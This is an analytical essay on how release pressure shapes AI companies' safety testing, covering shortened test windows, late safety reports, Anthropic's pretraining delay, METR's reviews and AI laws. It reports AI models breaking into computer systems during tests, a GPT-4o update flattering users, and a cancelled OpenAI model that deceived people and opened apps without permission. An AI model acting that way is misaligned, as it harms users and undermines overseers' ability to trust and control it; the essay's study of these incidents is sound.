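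Real failures have occurred in unusual settings. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models were deliberately running without some of their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in documents about earlier models, so it had released models with weaknesses it knew about but hadn't managed to remove. Ordinary customers had little reason to care about these failures because they don't ask Claude to attack computers with its safeguards off.

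The time this kind of work needs has no obvious upper limit. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model, so developers can't fully align one by working through such a list. A company can tell when its chatbot has mostly stopped inventing facts, but it has no similar way to tell when it has done enough about failures it has never seen, so the release date may determine when that work stops.

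## What AI companies have done under release pressure

AI companies often release new models within weeks of one another. Since 2023, testers have described safety tests squeezed into days, and in 2026 two companies cancelled or delayed models on safety grounds. Public documents, such as dated safety reports, support part of this record. Much of the rest comes from companies' statements about themselves or from anonymous staff and testers.

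### From six months to a few days

OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. That work began before November 2022, when the success of ChatGPT showed OpenAI's rivals how much money was at stake.

Later accounts, most of them anonymous, describe much shorter tests. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff were invited to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had cut no corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

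In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing who said that staff and outside testers now had days to assess a new model, and that some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Its head of safety systems at the time said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

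Both sides could be right. Automated tests would have to work nearly nine times as fast to find in a week what once took two months. That is plausible for tests a computer can score. But a program runs only the tests someone thought to write, and a danger that surfaces after two months may be one nobody expected. The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the change, because OpenAI used those six months to improve the model's behaviour as well as to test it.

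METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (METR, 2026). METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit its summary. Ten business days may be enough to check a company's claims for obvious errors, but it leaves little time to investigate unexpected results.

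### A flattering update and some late reports

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. By the company's own account, the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched the update anyway.

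OpenAI did not blame a deadline. Its testers had already noticed something wrong, so a longer test might have changed little unless the company had given their judgement more weight. It later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a score.

Other companies published safety reports after people were already using their models. The dates are public:

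| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research tool | 2 February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at release, because OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later |

Google called its March release experimental, but people outside the company could use it. The late reports show that the companies were willing to postpone the part of safety work that lets outsiders check the rest. The tests themselves may have been on time, and Google said it had tested the model before release. Austin's model of hidden shortcuts would predict the delay in reporting, because few customers would have noticed it.

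### A pause and a cancelled model

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first outside assessment to cover several rival AI companies at once. The month-long pilot, which ended on 16 March, assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape the companies' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the results. The companies agreed to take part before that summer's widely reported incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computer systems without permission.

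The steps that followed were clearly reactions. In August, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had described a two-week pause in training and new security controls. On 31 August, Anthropic listed changes it had made in the month since disclosing its own incidents. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

OpenAI went on releasing models quickly. It launched GPT-6 Astra early in September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026,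 *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is the best public evidence that a safety test can stop the release of a finished model with a launch date. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about two to six weeks after the cancelled model was due. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since many buyers would have noticed it lying to them or opening their apps without permission. A cancellation over a flaw that customers couldn't see would be stronger evidence.

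Seven weeks is a short time to fix deception. A company can quickly pass a test that its last model failed by training the next one on similar cases, the shortcut Kutasov and colleagues warned about. An outsider would learn more from new tests that OpenAI had never used in training than from a pass on the old ones.

### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay, but news reports differed on what he had delayed. ABC News reported a delay in training (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), while Eadicicco reported a pause in releases (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

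In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei wrote that the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on training.

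Anthropic also took two steps with models it had already trained, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), which draws on the same essay. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that detect misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one model until it had done more tests. It withdrew none of the models that customers were using.

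Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. Anthropic loses less than the full six weeks because it continued smaller research projects, which he expects to make up some of the time, though far from all of it. He also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

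Everything public about the delay comes from Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a pretence. To settle this, an outsider would need to see Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision.

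### Protected in advance, or a reaction?

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had acted to hold itself to a higher standard. That may be true of the November decision alone, but in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the incident involving OpenAI's agents, which he thought every AI company should treat as if it had happened to them.

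The sequence resembles the reforms at Microsoft after the viruses of 2001 and at OpenSSL after Heartbleed. In each case, people had warned about the danger for years, but the large change came after a visible failure. The AI companies, however, reacted to smaller losses. By Amodei's account, the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, whereas US regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash.

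Anthropic's delay also came unusually early, before pretraining. Microsoft stopped work on a system that was nearly finished, and the FDA's deadlines seem to have rushed the last steps of a review. A delay before pretraining leaves time for decisions that are hard to reverse later, such as how to secure the model's weights before they exist and could be stolen.

Whether the time is useful depends on what researchers can learn in it. Amodei argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about aligning stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, but six weeks is at most about a ninth of that time.

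Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment. According to Rojas, Amodei wants a law to require at least 60 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of what it thinks every company should observe. The gap gives a rough idea of how much competition still holds Anthropic back. Part of it may be caution about an untried rule, but the models of racing also predict such a gap, since no company loses its place when all of them have to wait.

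Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay came out, ABC News reported, though other news may have moved them. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier, so, like Microsoft in 2002, it could afford to wait. A smaller developer that needed to release its next model to raise money might not have been able to wait.

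### Outside judgments

The most useful outside assessments concern Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covered the models the company had in use up to July, including some it had not released. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed for eleven months. The gap looks more like an oversight that could happen without a deadline, as with Microsoft's forgotten signing key, than like a test cut short for a launch.

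In October, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that the public version leaves out, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

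If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, we can't assume that more capable models will be safe too. METR also estimated, according to ABC News, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a safety team has about half as long to prepare for each gain in ability. METR's review found that safety work was not the main thing keeping the risk low, which supports part of the fear about first versions of powerful AI. The review doesn't show that haste was the reason. It may be that nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment, however much time a company allows.

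Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR had looked at similar evidence, and neither could be sure whether the models had crossed it. Release pressure gives a developer a reason to interpret such evidence in its own favour.

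Readers can't easily judge for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Competition makes outside checks necessary, but it also gives companies a reason to keep the results private.

Some critics think that the standard is too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it "woefully inadequate" and argues that Anthropic speeds up its rivals by staying in the lead. Amodei addresses that kind of objection in his essay. He admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but says that a leader has more power to spread good practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring. When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular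 safety practice, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in it. If he is right, competition for staff encourages safety practices even as competition for customers discourages them.

### Staff, computing and money

Few figures on AI companies' safety spending are public. The best-known promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI said it would give a new alignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, just after OpenAI broke up the team, Fortune cited anonymous sources who said the team had never received close to that share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly as he resigned that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His statement is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts because he put his name to it, although he was leaving after a disagreement.

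That case fits the claim that developers cut safety work more than other work, because OpenAI's total computing was growing quickly at the time. But it involves only one team, and OpenAI did alignment work elsewhere in the company.

Anthropic, by contrast, has been moving staff to safety work. According to Rojas, it had moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to alignment and security, and was now moving more than 100 others. Reassigning staff shows priority better than hiring does, because other teams lose the people that the safety teams gain. The salaries are a small expense for Anthropic, which Kahn reported in August was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Even at $2 million each a year, 100 engineers would cost about 0.3 percent of that. The greater sacrifice is the work they would otherwise have done on the next model.

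Outsiders can't tell whether safety's share of the company's resources is growing without knowing the total number of technical staff or the share of computing that goes to safety. Publishing both figures every year would make these promises testable.

### Promises with an exit

The large AI developers have written safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model must have once it reaches those abilities. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is Microsoft's bug bar, which also set the standard in advance.

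Some safety frameworks let a company lower its standards if a rival doesn't meet them. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had gone further and dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. One of its founders told the magazine he saw little sense in one company making such promises while competitors pressed on.

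An exception of this kind makes every careful company's safeguards depend on the least careful company. If four rivals each had an independent 10 percent chance of releasing an unprotected system in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 34 percent. Microsoft's bug bar had no such exception, so a flaw in a competitor's product did not make the same flaw acceptable in Windows.

The case for the exit is that holding back alone may achieve nothing. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the example of a company that sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI first, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone makes a bad outcome more likely. The weakness of the argument is that every company can believe this about itself, and if four developers each think they are the safest, none of them stops.

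Anthropic's six-week delay came nine months after it had reportedly dropped its pledge. Executives chose the delay and could have decided against it. The company's August report also lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, but a company that can revise a threshold between models is less firmly bound than a team that must meet a bug bar. Amodei's proposed law would go further by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain abilities unless safety had improved to match, much as Google's error budget stops new features when a service has failed too often.

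Anthropic's *Risk Report* also describes a review that takes place before staff start using a new model internally. An AI agent can write code and run experiments for months before its first version reaches customers, so a review at release could come too late. Ordinary software has less need for an early review because an unreleased program seldom does much harm.

### Evaluators inside the company

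In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

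METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, so they are more independent than the people who carried out Microsoft's Final Security Review. However, METR's staff have less power, because they can report a problem but cannot hold back a release.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Unlike METR, bank supervisors have a legal right of access that a bank can't end.

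Product makers chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products under the Common Criteria, which created a related problem. METR's September evaluation was unpaid, but METR still depended on the developer for access. Even so, METR called Anthropic's report inadequate in its October review, and Anthropic allowed the review to be published. That is some evidence of independence, though a company might be less willing to allow publication of a finding that threatened an imminent launch.

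### Laws in force

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most powerful models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, publish a report by the time a new model is released, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
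| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the weights, and report serious incidents | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

California's law works mainly through disclosure, like Project Zero's publication of software flaws. It would have covered gaps like those of 2025, because it requires a large developer to publish its report by the time it releases a new frontier model. But it sets no minimum length for tests and no result that a model must achieve. Publication alone may not slow a race, as with the accuracy of protein structures. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

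The EU's duties are closer to the design rules in the Cyber Resilience Act, because developers have to assess and reduce risks as well as describe them. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or nearly $2 billion for the same company. The European Commission has been able to fine AI developers for only four months, so it is too early to say whether this power changes what companies do before a release.

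Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises the pace of AI lawmaking. California passed SB 53, which mostly requires transparency, in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. Amodei has supported such laws but now wants binding ones. In another essay, he argues that developers should have to run technical tests on frontier models, as aircraft makers must on their planes.

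A compulsory test before release would delay every rival equally, but it could be too slow, as the US National Security Agency's tests of computer systems were. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after METR published its summary on Mythos 5.1. At that rate, a developer would finish two more versions before a regulator completed a six-month test of the first.
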